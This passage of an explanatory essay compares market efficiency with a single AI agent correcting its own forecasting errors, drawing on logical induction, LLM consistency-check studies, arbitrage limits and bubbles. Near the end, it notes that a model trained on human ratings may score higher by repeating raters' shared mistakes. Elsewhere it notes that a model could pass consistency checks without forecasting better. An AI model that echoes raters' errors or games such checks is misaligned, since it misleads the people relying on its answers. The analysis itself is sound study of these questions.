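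This is a worst case, and a small change can remove it. If each bit has a 60% chance of being 1, someone who sees a 1 bids 0.40 and someone who sees a 0 bids 0.60, so a first price of 0.50 reveals that the bits differ. With a 51% chance, the first price still reveals this in theory, but the possible prices are only a cent apart, and the model assumes that nothing else disturbs them. Changing the contract instead would also help. If it pays when both bits are 1, its first price is 0, 0.25 or 0.50, and 0.25 means that the bits differ.

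Those traders always bid honestly. In *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, Ostrovsky (2012) lets them bluff or hold back to make more money later, and finds a condition under which pooling still succeeds. A contract is "separable" if, roughly, whenever its value is uncertain, at least one trader may have seen something that changes their estimate of it. The price of a separable contract always approaches the value implied by the traders' combined information. For any other contract, there are starting beliefs and trading strategies under which the price does not. The two-bit contract is not separable because neither bit alone changes anyone's estimate.

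In the later paper *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) let traders pay for extra signals and find that nearly every contract pools their information once signals are cheap enough. But Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show that even separable contracts can fail to do so if some traders have only vague probabilities and dislike the uncertainty, and their prediction market experiment supported this.

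### One agent that has read what many people wrote

A single agent that has both bits can compare them directly if it notices that they are related. This gives it an advantage over a market, whose traders see each other's information only through prices.

Language models get much of their information from training on text written by a very large number of people. GPT-4o came up with better plans than the villain of *Age of Ultron*, though *If Anyone Builds It* allows that the model may have found them on the internet. If so, training had pooled the ideas of many writers in one system.

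Training weights its sources differently from a market, however. In the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, whether or not the text is true. A common myth may appear in thousands of documents and its correction in a few dozen, and no writer loses influence for being wrong. A model can learn that textbooks and gossip forums differ, so it need not average them. Developers also train models further on problems with answers they can check, such as mathematics and programming, which rewards accuracy. Such training is much harder for questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

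### Averaging runs and models

The simplest way to pool forecasts is to average them. In one online sports prediction contest that Beygelzimer and colleagues mention, the plain average beat 99.7% of the participants. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, explains why averages do well on the Brier score. Suppose two forecasts of an event are 90% and 50%, and the event happens. They score 0.01 and 0.25, an average of 0.13, while their average forecast of 70% scores 0.09. The gain of 0.04 is the variance of the two forecasts, so it would be the same if the event had not happened, and it would be zero if the forecasts were identical.

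A language model usually gives slightly different answers each time it is asked the same question, so it is possible to average several forecasts from one model. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) compared ordinary forecasts from GPT-5.1, which had a search tool, with the average of ten independent runs.

| Measure (lower is better) | Ordinary forecast | Average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
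| Brier score | 0.152 | 0.142 |
| Inconsistency between an event and its opposite | 0.047 | 0.011 |
| Inconsistency across a full set of alternatives | 0.224 | 0.176 |

The Brier score fell by 6.6%. An ordinary forecast from this model was therefore inefficient relative to anyone who could run it nine more times, because a run above the average was more likely to be too high. If the runs are independent draws, averaging ten of them should give nine tenths of the gain from averaging an unlimited number. The score would level off at about 0.141, and more runs could not remove what the model gets wrong on average.

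Using different models should help more if they make different mistakes. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) had seven models forecast 104 football matches, and their average beat the typical model by only 0.0047 on a Brier score summed over three possible results. A gain that small implies the models' forecasts were typically only about four percentage points from their average. In a comparison with bookmakers' closing odds, the best model scored 0.497 and the bookmakers 0.498. There may therefore have been little more to know about these matches, so the closeness of the models' forecasts need not mean they shared a large error.

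### When the sources share their errors

Suppose each forecast has a typical error of 10 percentage points. If the errors are independent, averaging ten forecasts cuts the typical error to about 3.2 points. If any two errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten forecasts only cuts it to 7.4, and no number of forecasts gets it below 7.1. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) finds that language models' errors are strongly correlated and derives a similar lower limit on the error of their combined answers. In one of its examples, a mixed group of models with an average accuracy of 72% gets a question right, while a group averaging 81% gets it wrong because almost all the GPT models in it make the same mistake.

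Agreement among similar models is therefore weak evidence that they are right. A market can have the same problem if all its traders read the same newspaper, but anyone who sees a mistake they share can join and bet against them. A group of ten copies of one model has no such outsider unless the developer adds one.

*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) argues that a language model can improve an existing forecast, such as a market price, even if the model is the less accurate forecaster. The model's disagreement with the forecast only has to help correct it. Suppose a strong system forecasts 60% and a weaker one forecasts 70%, and in such cases the event happens 63% of the time. The strong system is closer to the truth, but an observer who has both numbers can still improve on it. The strong system is efficient relative to this observer only if it has already taken into account everything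 useful in the weaker one's disagreement.

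## Whether one agent can correct itself without competitors

Pooling forecasts does not remove an error that all the forecasters share. In a market, an outsider can profit by correcting the error. A single agent has nobody trading against it, so it needs another way to find and fix its mistakes.

### How trading shrinks an error

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a bill passes costs 50 cents, and a trader who has counted the votes knows the bill has a 60% chance of passing. The trader's purchases will push the price up to 60 cents, where the contract is no longer a bargain.

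In Hanson's automated market maker, moving the price from p to q earns w × ln(q/p) if the event happens and w × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't, where w sets the size of the market. With w = $1,000 and a true probability of 0.60, moving the price from 0.50 to 0.60 earns 0.6 × $182 − 0.4 × $223, or about $20 on average. If somebody else has already moved the price to 0.55, the rest of the correction earns only about $5. Correcting an error half as large earns roughly a quarter as much, so a trader who must spend $10 on research will fix the large error and leave the small one.

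Correcting market prices requires many people searching independently, because nobody knows beforehand who will notice a given error. Whoever corrects the error has to gain by it. Outsiders must also be free to join, since the existing traders may all be making the same mistake. Even then, some mispricings that professionals know about last for years, often because betting against them is risky.

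A company can keep making a widely recognized mistake when nobody is rewarded for correcting it. Arbital points out that a company's share price often jumps when it reverses a decision that many investors had long considered a mistake, for example by firing its chief executive. Those investors could make the share price reflect their opinion by selling, but they couldn't profit from correcting the decision itself, so it stood for years.

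A single agent meets these conditions only partly. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model, but the copies tend to make the same mistakes. Training works somewhat like a reward, since it makes successful kinds of answer more likely, but a finished model usually isn't rewarded for finding an error in its own answer. Outsiders have the least influence. Someone who notices that a model's estimates are too low can't raise them directly, as a trader can raise a price by buying. The estimates change only if the model responds to the criticism or the developer acts on it.

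### The argument that an agent needs no competitors

According to Arbital, a superintelligence can also use any thought process that lets a person predict its error, so it can correct the error itself. A market needs the trader who counted the votes because the other traders haven't counted them. An agent that has the count and can do the arithmetic can work out the result itself without paying anyone for it.

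However, an agent may never carry out a line of reasoning it is capable of. An estimate can be checked in far more ways than any agent can try, and a person who finds a revealing check may have been lucky. In a market of a million people, only one needs to be that lucky. The argument is therefore most convincing for obvious checks, such as remembering that hydrogen atoms are light, and for objections that a critic has already put to the agent.

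The short proof from the Arbital comments would close this gap if both its premises held. The first is that an AI corrects any bias it knows about, and the second is that a superintelligence is by definition better than people at predicting the errors left in its own estimates.

Premise 1 is reasonable for an agent that reports its estimates sincerely. A person who knows that an optical illusion makes one line look longer can still report that the lines are equal. But knowing about a bias helps only if it changes the answer. In the experiments by He and colleagues, telling models to think critically barely reduced their drift towards their first answers, so a general warning about bias may do little.

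For some claims, an agent has no way to correct its error. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) discusses sentences that are true exactly when a reasoner gives them a probability below a certain number, such as 50%. An answer of 40% makes the sentence true, so the answer was too low, while an answer of 50% or more makes it false, so the answer was too high. The agent can work this out as easily as anyone else, but every other answer it could give is also wrong in a predictable direction. Premise 1 therefore has exceptions, though few practical questions are about the agent's own answer.

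Premise 2 is the bigger problem, because it isn't enough for an AI to predict its own errors better than people do on average. The AI might predict 95% of its errors and people only 20%, but people could still predict some of the 5% that the AI misses. If the premise instead covers every error that people can predict, it nearly assumes the conclusion, since the AI's errors include those about wheat harvests, elections and everything else. Making the premise true by definition leaves open whether any real system, however capable, fits the definition.

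Chess engines show that a system can be far better than people and still make errors that a novice can recognise. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game, so the rating should stay the same. Among 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.75 in 0.02%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that let White force checkmate. After that move, its estimate of Black's chance of winning fell to zero.

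A novice who gets ratings of 0.9 and 0.1 for the same position doesn't know its true value, but can reasonably guess that the 0.9 is too high. A short program could run this check and average the ratings, but the engine doesn't do this by itself. Giving Leela eight times as much search cut failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also used an algorithm that searched for positions with inconsistent ratings and found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling. Traders looking for profit search a market's prices in much the same way.

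### A program that simulates its own market

Logical induction is a mathematical method that lets one program simulate its own competitors. Garrabrant and colleagues designed it for uncertainty about facts that a reasoner could work out but hasn't yet. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from arithmetic, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A real reasoner has to do the calculation first. The proof that an efficient estimate has no predictable error avoided this difficulty by assuming the agent had already calculated everything correctly.

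The program sets a price for each mathematical statement. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of $0.75 represents a probability of 75%. A separate process slowly publishes proofs, for example all proofs of up to n characters by day n. The traders are computer programs too, and each must be "efficiently computable", meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.

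A trader exploits the prices if it has unlimited possible gains but limited possible losses. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader's losses never reach $50, and afterwards it gains 50 cents a day forever. A program is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can exploit its prices.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a program exists by building one, which works as follows:

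1. It goes through a list of all efficiently computable traders and admits one more each day.
2. It gives each trader a budget and scales down any order that could lose more than the budget in a case the published proofs still allow. Every trader appears in many versions with different budgets.
3. It adds up all the orders, with smaller weights for traders further down the list, as if they came from one combined trader.
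4. It looks for prices at which the combined trader has almost nothing to gain. If the combined trader would buy at some price and sell at a higher one, there must be a price in between at which it does neither, because the rules require orders to change smoothly with prices. A fixed-point theorem extends this argument to many statements at once.

On day n, the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1, its total gain stays below $1. The weights and budgets also ensure that if any single trader could exploit the prices, the combined trader could too, so no single trader can.

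In the limit, the prices become consistent, and every provable statement has a price of 1. The program also learns patterns long before it has the proofs. Suppose a very slow computation outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input, but no general proof of this exists. For large enough n, the program will be nearly certain by day n that the nth output is one of the three, even if computing that output would take far longer. Otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying these claims at low prices. The program's current probabilities also approach what it expects its later ones to be, which is the martingale condition again. For the paradoxical sentences about 50%, its probabilities approach 50% so closely that no efficient trader can predict whether they will be above or below it.

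The method guarantees very little at any finite time. For a given pattern and degree of accuracy, the prices are accurate enough after some day, but the theorem sets no limit on how late that day may be. The prices could be nonsense for the first million days and still meet the criterion. A trader could also make a million dollars, as long as its profit eventually stops growing. The weights give some idea of how slow learning might be. The fiftieth trader on the list can't trade until day 50, and all its versions together have a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰, which is less than a quadrillionth. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical.

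One program can therefore correct itself without outside competitors if it simulates them, runs for long enough and eventually learns which were right. The simulated competitors include every efficient strategy, so entry is open in that sense, but a person with information the program has never received can still predict its errors.

A simulated trader can profit even from statements that nobody ever proves. Suppose it buys ten shares in each of two statements, at 20 and 30 cents a share, for $5 in total. A proof then shows that at least one of the statements is true. Together the shares must be worth at least $10, although nobody knows which statement is true. Similar reasoning can reveal an error in a forecast before the outcome is known.

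### Forecasts that contradict each other

Suppose a forecaster gives event A a 60% chance and not-A a 50% chance, and will buy contracts at those prices. Somebody sells the forecaster one of each for a total of $1.10. Exactly one of them will pay $1, so the forecaster loses 10 cents whatever happens.

Fluri and colleagues used rules of this kind to check forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They asked about events and their opposites, reworded the same question, and requested forecasts for several different years of quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the men's 100-metre record. They also checked whether the models' conditional probabilities obeyed Bayes' rule. The table gives the share of cases with a violation above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For an event and its opposite, this means the two probabilities added up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

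| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Reworded question | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantity that moves one way | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

They then told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together. Its failures on opposite questions fell to 2.9%, but its failures on reworded questions rose to 17.3%. This is a small experiment with old models, but it gives little reason to expect that fixing one kind of inconsistency will fix the others.

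Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use the profit an arbitrageur could guarantee as a common scale for ten consistency checks. They assume that the forecaster trades like Hanson's market maker, so its prices move as the arbitrageur trades. If w = $1 and the forecaster gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite 50%, the arbitrageur can guarantee a profit of about 1 cent, and the trading moves the forecasts to roughly 55% and 45%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but the guaranteed profit is more than five times as large because the measure penalises errors near certainty more heavily. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored at least as badly as the 60% and 50% pair on 58% of the pairs of opposites taken from forecasting sites.

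The study also tested whether more consistent forecasters were more accurate, using models from 2024 and already resolved questions. Besides the arbitrage measure, it used a statistical one that compares each inconsistency with the random noise expected from a consistent forecaster. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the Brier score across forecasters. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters were less accurate. For comparison, the last row uses errors on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

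| Measure | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| All ten checks, arbitrage | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| All ten checks, statistical | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Conditional probabilities, arbitrage | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Event and its opposite, arbitrage | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Errors on MMLU | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Overall, consistency predicted accuracy, and somewhat better than MMLU did. The correlation of 0.92 probably overstates how well the method works, since it is the highest of forty correlations for individual checks. Paleka and colleagues also acknowledge that part of the relationship exists because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

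Removing a model's inconsistencies may not make it more accurate. To test this, Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, which asks GPT-4o-mini several related questions, trades the answers against each other and reports the corrected probability. Its forecasts became more consistent on the checks it used, but neither their consistency on other checks nor their accuracy reliably improved. If the true chance of A is 90%, changing the forecasts for A and not-A from 60% and 50% to 55% and 45% makes them consistent but leaves the first far too low and the second too high. In the later GPT-5.1 experiment, averaging ten runs likewise reduced this kind of inconsistency far more than it improved accuracy.

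### Training as a substitute for competition

For most AI systems, training is the nearest equivalent to arbitrage. An algorithm scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to improve the score, much as a trade moves a price. Training can correct millions of errors without a competitor. But traders in a market can profit from finding a kind of error that nobody had thought of, while training directly corrects only what the developers chose to score. Improvements may carry over to other tasks, but this is not guaranteed.

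Scoring a model on consistency is risky because a model that answers 50% to every question perfectly passes the checks on opposite and reworded questions. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to satisfy such checks without forecasting any better, and they suggest using a second model to find checks that the first will fail. The second model would act like a trader looking for mispricings, but the developers would still decide which kinds of failure to reward it for finding.

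Scoring forecasts against what happened avoids the problem, but developers may have to wait years for the answers. Paleka and colleagues made a set of 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve in 2028 because nobody could score the forecasts themselves sooner. Even where results come quickly, as in chess, rare cases may have little effect on the score. Leela's inconsistent ratings of pawnless positions may be an example. Such positions are uncommon in games, and an engine can win nearly all its games without rating them consistently.

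## Why known mispricing can last: anomalies, limits to arbitrage and bubbles

Traders can earn a lot by correcting errors in market prices, yet some mispricings have lasted for decades after economists published them. Many of the reasons involve money, such as the cost of borrowing a share or the impatience of a fund's investors, and these don't apply to a single agent. Other reasons don't involve money, and could leave even a very capable agent with a mistake that everyone knows about.

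### Patterns that outlive their discovery

An anomaly is a pattern in returns that a standard model of risk does not explain. One of the best known is momentum, in which shares that have done best over the past three to twelve months tend to keep beating the worst performers for some months afterwards. Another is the drift after earnings announcements. When a company reports surprisingly good earnings, its share price jumps and then tends to keep rising for weeks, much as a slow forecaster revises an estimate in several small steps. A third is the value effect, in which shares that are cheap relative to a company's assets or profits earn more on average than expensive ones.

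In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff examined 97 predictors of this kind from 80 academic studies. For most of these, they ranked shares by the predictor, bought the fifth with the highest expected returns and sold short the fifth with the lowest. Selling short means borrowing a share, selling it and buying it back later, which makes money if the price falls.

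| Period | Average return per month | Estimated decline |
|---|---|---|
| The original study's data | 0.582% | |
| After those data end, before publication | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.264% | 58% |

The declines come from a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier returns, so they differ slightly from what the raw averages imply.

Part of the first drop is due to luck, because researchers tend to notice patterns that happened to be strong in their own data. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as an upper limit on this effect, since some traders probably knew about the patterns before publication. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it. After publication, trading in the affected shares increased, and short-sellers shifted towards the shares with low expected returns. Investors would have had no reason to change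 their trades if the returns had only been payment for risk.

About 42% of the original return survived over an average of 13 years after publication. The surviving return was roughly 0.25% a month before trading costs, and higher for patterns concentrated in shares that are risky or expensive to trade. Results also varied widely between patterns. Earlier studies cited by McLean and Pontiff found that momentum returns increased after a 1993 paper on them, while index funds based on the value effect stopped earning abnormal returns.

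Economists disagree about how many anomalies were ever real. In *Replicating Anomalies* (2020), Hou, Xue and Zhang retested 452 of them, giving less weight to very small companies, and 65% missed the usual standard for statistical significance. But in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (2023), Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen found that most anomalies can be replicated and also appear in new data from 93 countries. They grouped anomalies into 13 themes and used evidence about each anomaly to help estimate similar ones. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a weak pattern can fail a test on its own but look real when many related patterns point the same way.

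*Why and how systematic strategies decay*, a paper from the fund manager CFM, measures how much an anomaly's Sharpe ratio (average return above cash, divided by how much returns vary) drops outside the original data. The drop is five percentage points larger for each later year of publication. This may be because more money is chasing each new anomaly, or because researchers are searching the same data harder and finding more flukes. Other predictors of the drop favour the second explanation. For example, the drop is larger for anomalies that take more operations to calculate, and each extra operation gives researchers another way to fit past data.

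Some reported biases in AI models will be flukes too, so a model's later answers will probably look less biased than the first report suggested. But readers who learn of a bias can't correct the model's answers by trading against them, as they can with a market anomaly. The developer might remove the bias completely, since trading costs don't limit the correction, or might do nothing. The gradual, partial decay of market anomalies is therefore a poor guide to what happens to an agent's known errors.

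### Being right too early

A trader who correctly spots a mispricing can run out of money before the price is corrected. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) begins with two contracts for the same German government bonds, one trading in London at DM240,000 and the other in Frankfurt at DM245,000. If the contracts are identical, a trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt is sure to make DM5,000 eventually. But the exchanges require a deposit of DM6,500, and if the Frankfurt price first rises to DM250,000, the trader has to pay another DM5,000 immediately. A trader without the cash must close the position at a loss.

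Most professional arbitrageurs also use other people's money. Their investors usually don't understand the trades and can't tell whether a fund that lost money was unlucky or incompetent, so they may reasonably withdraw after a loss, even though the fund's opportunities may have improved.

Shleifer and Vishny give a numerical example of this, restated here in dollars. A million shares are each worth $100, but only the funds know that.

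1. Other traders are too pessimistic and will spend only $70 million on the shares. The funds invest all their $20 million, so the price is $90 and the funds own about 222,000 shares.
2. The other traders become more pessimistic and will now spend only $60 million. The price falls, and for each dollar the funds lose, their investors withdraw another 20 cents. The price settles at $76.36. The funds have lost about $3 million and must pay out another $0.6 million, so they sell about 8,000 shares.
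3. Everyone learns the true value, and the price returns to $100.

A share bought at $90 earns 11% by the end, while one bought at $76.36 earns 31%, so the funds are selling when buying would be most profitable.

In this example, though, the withdrawals lower the price much less than the loss itself does. The price would have been $77.14 if the investors had left their remaining money in the funds, and $80 if they had topped the funds back up to $20 million. If more nervous investors withdrew two dollars for every dollar lost, the funds would have nothing left and the price would fall to $60, the same as if there were no arbitrageurs.

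Fear of such losses also weakens arbitrage from the start. If the funds see more than a 35% chance that the pessimism will deepen, they hold back some cash. At 50%, they invest only $17.4 million, and the first price is $87.43 instead of $90.

Some funds can prevent quick withdrawals, and outside investors could in principle buy. Shleifer and Vishny reply that lenders often demand their money back even faster than investors do, and that outsiders rarely have the specialist knowledge or reputation needed. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management ran into this problem in 1998. It had bet that certain prices would converge, but they moved further apart after Russia defaulted on its debt. The fund couldn't meet demands for cash and had to close positions that might later have been profitable.

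An agent doesn't have to raise money to maintain an estimate, so it faces no direct counterpart to withdrawn capital. But a similar problem could arise if it weights its internal forecasts by their records, because, like the funds' investors, it can't easily tell from a poor record whether a forecast is wrong or merely early. Suppose each mistake halves a forecast's weight, as in one version of the Weighted Majority algorithm. If a forecast wrongly predicts a financial crisis ten years in a row, its weight relative to one that made no mistakes falls to about a thousandth of what it was. If the crisis comes in the eleventh year, the agent will barely have taken the warning into account.

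### When nobody can bet against a price

If traders cannot borrow a share, they cannot sell it short, so people who think it is overpriced can only refuse to buy it. The most enthusiastic buyers then set the price.

In March 2000, the computer networking company 3Com sold the public about 5% of Palm, its handheld computer subsidiary. It planned to give the rest to its own shareholders later that year, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share should therefore have cost at least 1.5 times as much as a Palm share, because its owner would also keep a stake in 3Com's other business, which couldn't be worth less than zero.

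Lamont and Thaler's *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (2003) reports that Palm shares closed at $95.06 on their first day of trading. At that price, the Palm shares that came with each 3Com share were worth about $145, yet 3Com closed at $81.81. The two prices implied that the rest of 3Com, a profitable business with more than $10 a share in cash and securities, was worth minus $63 a share, or minus $22 billion in total.

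The *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* discussed the mispricing the next day, but it lasted for months. To profit from it, traders had to short Palm, which was very expensive or impossible. When traders can't short an overpriced share, they have no easy profit to take, and Lamont and Thaler call this "market efficiency with very wrong prices". Palm was one of six clear cases they found among 18 planned spin-offs between 1996 and 2000.

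*A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles* (Cherkes, Jones and Spatt, 2024) argues that the prices were rational. People who owned Palm shares could lend them to short-sellers for fees of up to 60% a year, but 3Com could not lend out the Palm shares it held. For example, if a Palm share costs $100 and $28 of that is the value of the fees its owner can collect before the spin-off, the same share inside 3Com is worth only $72. The 1.5 Palm shares that come with each 3Com share then add $108 to its value, not $150. Investors also couldn't be sure that the spin-off would happen. An earlier study found 84 cases in which a parent company seemed to be worth less than its stake in a subsidiary, and in 30% of them the prices never converged.

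Lending fees alone probably do not explain the gap on the first day. If the rest of 3Com was worth at least zero, a Palm share held through 3Com was worth at most $81.81/1.525, or about $54, 44% below Palm's market price. Lending fees averaged about 25% a year between 10 April and 9 May. At that rate, nine months of fees, up to the planned deadline in December, would explain a gap of only about 19%. Doubts about the spin-off or expectations of higher fees must explain the rest, and fees did rise to about 50% after 9 May.

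Somebody also had to own Palm shares without lending them out. Cherkes and colleagues call this the one remaining puzzle, and suggest these owners may have doubted the spin-off would go ahead. Lamont and Thaler think buyers were irrational or badly informed. Neither group claims that traders missed an easy profit.

A particular house is even harder to short than a Palm share. In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky imagines a town called Boomville with 10,000 houses for sale. Twenty thousand optimists think that prices can only go up, while 10,000 hedge fund managers expect the local shale-oil business to collapse. The managers can refuse to buy, but they can't borrow somebody's house and sell it. The optimists bid against each other until half of them give up, leaving prices that the managers know are too high. If a house were on sale for much less than its likely future price, one of the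 managers would soon buy it, so the town may have many overpriced houses but few bargains. Only people who already own a house can profit from the overpricing, by selling.

Shares in start-ups have the same problem. Yudkowsky's example is Color Labs, a photo-sharing company that raised $41 million. Users of the forum Hacker News predicted at the time that it would fail, but they had no way to bet against it. It did fail, and its team went to Apple for $7 million.

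Fees and trading limits can keep a price wrong, whether it is too high or too low. At one point during the 2016 American election, prices implied that Hillary Clinton had a 60% chance of winning on the prediction market PredictIt and an 80% chance on Betfair. Before fees, a trader could get a nearly certain dollar for 80 cents by buying Clinton at 60 cents on PredictIt and Donald Trump at 20 cents on Betfair. But American rules limited access to Betfair, and PredictIt capped each bet at $850 and took 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals. Yudkowsky calculated that buying Clinton on PredictIt would earn him little more than $30 on average after tax.

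A single agent can lower an estimate as easily as raise it, so a ban on short sales has no direct counterpart either. But an agent can have a known error that nothing forces it to correct. For example, the chess engine Leela rates pawnless positions inconsistently, which seldom makes it lose a game.

An agent's known errors can also be one-sided. Suppose doctors complain whenever a diagnostic model misses an illness but rarely report false alarms. A developer who relies on their complaints will keep adjusting the model towards overdiagnosis. The bias may last for years even if every doctor knows which way the model errs. A superintelligence could presumably correct such a bias if it had an incentive to, but here it has none. The efficiency argument shows at most that the agent is able to make the correction.

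### Prices that move too much

In 1981, Robert Shiller introduced a test of efficiency that doesn't require an observer to find a profitable trade. Let X be the value of the dividends a company eventually pays and P an efficient price, which means that P is the expected value of X given what investors know. The error e = X − P must be uncorrelated with the price, because otherwise investors could use the price to predict the error. Therefore

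Var(X) = Var(P) + Var(e),

where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely something varies. A variance can't be negative, so an efficient price must vary no more than the value it estimates.

Suppose an asset will eventually be worth either $90 or $110, with equal probability. Investors who know only this will pay $100 every time, and investors who know the outcome will pay $90 or $110. An efficient price could not swing between $80 and $120, because $120 would be too high whichever outcome occurred.

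Shiller compared a century of American share prices with the dividends that followed. He estimated that prices were five to thirteen times as volatile as new information about dividends could explain. Critics objected to his assumptions that dividends grow along a steady trend and that investors always require the same return. If investors demand a higher return in a recession, prices can fall sharply without any bad news about dividends. Fama and Shiller could therefore agree on the size of the swings and still disagree about whether they showed mispricing.

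The test is simpler for an agent that estimates a physical quantity, because it doesn't involve required returns. If wheat harvests typically differ from their average by 5% and an agent's estimates differ from that average by 8%, the agent is overreacting. A single agent can make this error without a crowd. An observer can improve the estimates by moving them towards the average, even without knowing what caused the overreaction.

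### Can anyone predict the end of a bubble?

People often cite bubbles as the clearest evidence against efficient markets. Fama, who finds the word "treacherous", defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", and asks people who believe in bubbles to show that they can predict the decline. Stories about famous crashes don't show this, because they leave out the booms that weren't followed by a crash. For example, American health sector shares more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by over 65% a year for another three years.

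Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) responded to this challenge in *Bubbles for Fama* by looking for American industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 cases between 1928 and 2012, and counted a case as a crash if prices then fell by 40% or more from any point in the next two years.

| | Crashed | Did not crash | All |
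|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 21 | 19 | 40 |
| Average return over the next two years | −42% | +46% | 0% |
| The same, relative to the market | −29% | +31% | 0% |

Results were similar in other countries, where 53 of 107 run-ups ended in a crash and the average two-year return again equaled the market's.

Fama was therefore right about average returns, but crashes were partly predictable. The probability of a crash was 20% after an industry had beaten the market by 50 percentage points over two years, 53% after a lead of 100 points, and 80% after a lead of 150. This is consistent with efficient prices, because the possibility of large further gains can offset a high chance of a crash.

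An average return of zero is still poor, because cash would have earned about 10% over the same two years. The industries look ordinary only because the whole market did just as badly. The market's poor performance may have been chance, since there are only 40 cases and many come from the same few booms.

Greenwood and colleagues also point out that Fama's argument uses only past prices, so it supports only the weak form of efficiency. Other public information helped predict returns. Run-ups that ended badly tended to have rising volatility, many newly issued shares, sharply accelerating prices and especially large gains among newer companies. At least five of the features they tested still predicted returns after they corrected for testing many at once. This is evidence against the semi-strong form, but it isn't strong, because the 40 cases include far fewer independent episodes. Four of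 them, for example, are different parts of the technology boom of the late 1990s.

Even an investor who correctly identified a bubble would have struggled to profit by selling short. In the 21 cases that crashed, prices rose another 30% on average over about six months before peaking. A short-seller would have taken those losses first, and a fund that sold short might also have had its investors withdraw their money.

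In December 1996, Shiller warned Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, that share prices were irrationally high. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, roughly doubled in a little over three years before losing nearly half its value. Even at the bottom, the index was higher than on the day of the warning, according to a Charles Schwab commentary in Advisor Perspectives (2026).

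Some professionals did better by buying into the bubble. In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004), Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel found that hedge funds invested heavily in technology shares during the boom and cut their holdings of many individual shares before those fell. The funds therefore made money without correcting the mispricing, and their buying may have made it worse. Their timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that they knew the shares were overpriced.

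In 2025 and 2026, investors argued over whether the shares of AI companies were a bubble, and Fama's challenge applies to them as well. A large rise in prices isn't enough to show a bubble. Greenwood and colleagues found that industries that had beaten the market by 100 percentage points over two years had about an even chance of crashing in the next two, but their average return afterwards was no worse than the market's. Someone who expects a crash would have a better case if volatility were rising, companies were issuing many new shares and the newest companies had gained the most. They should also say in advance how far prices will fall and by when. A later crash wouldn't settle the argument by itself, because an efficient price can also collapse on bad news. Sceptics can't easily short AI companies that are still private, so high valuations of those companies are weak evidence that informed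 investors think they are worth that much.

A bubble usually needs people who buy because they expect to sell at a higher price. Nobody can resell a single agent's estimate, so it can't have a bubble in quite this sense. It may still have a milder version, in which a belief grows stronger because it is already strong. He et al. measured a drift in language models' reasoning that looks like this, although the effect at each step was small. A model could also reinforce its own errors if developers trained later versions on text written by earlier ones.

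The hedge funds that bought technology shares have a closer parallel in AI training. Developers often train models on human ratings of their answers. If the raters share a mistaken belief, a model that could answer correctly may score higher by repeating the mistake, just as a fund that knew the shares were overpriced could make more money by buying them. More capability would not remove this error, because a more capable model would be better at predicting what the raters believe.

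## Efficiency as the outcome of competing strategies

The original hypothesis describes prices after traders have removed every error they can profit from. It doesn't cover how long this takes or what happens if the world changes in the meantime. Andrew Lo, a financial economist at MIT, proposed a theory of this process in *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis* (2004).

### Traders who learn by trial and error

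In Lo's theory, traders use rules of thumb, keeping those that make money and dropping those that lose it. Traders who lose too much leave the market. Lo told the CFA Institute (2017) that natural selection works on investors and institutions as it does on bacteria. A rule that suits one environment can do badly in another. The fight-or-flight response helps a person survive a street fight, but in a financial crisis it can make an investor sell at the worst moment.

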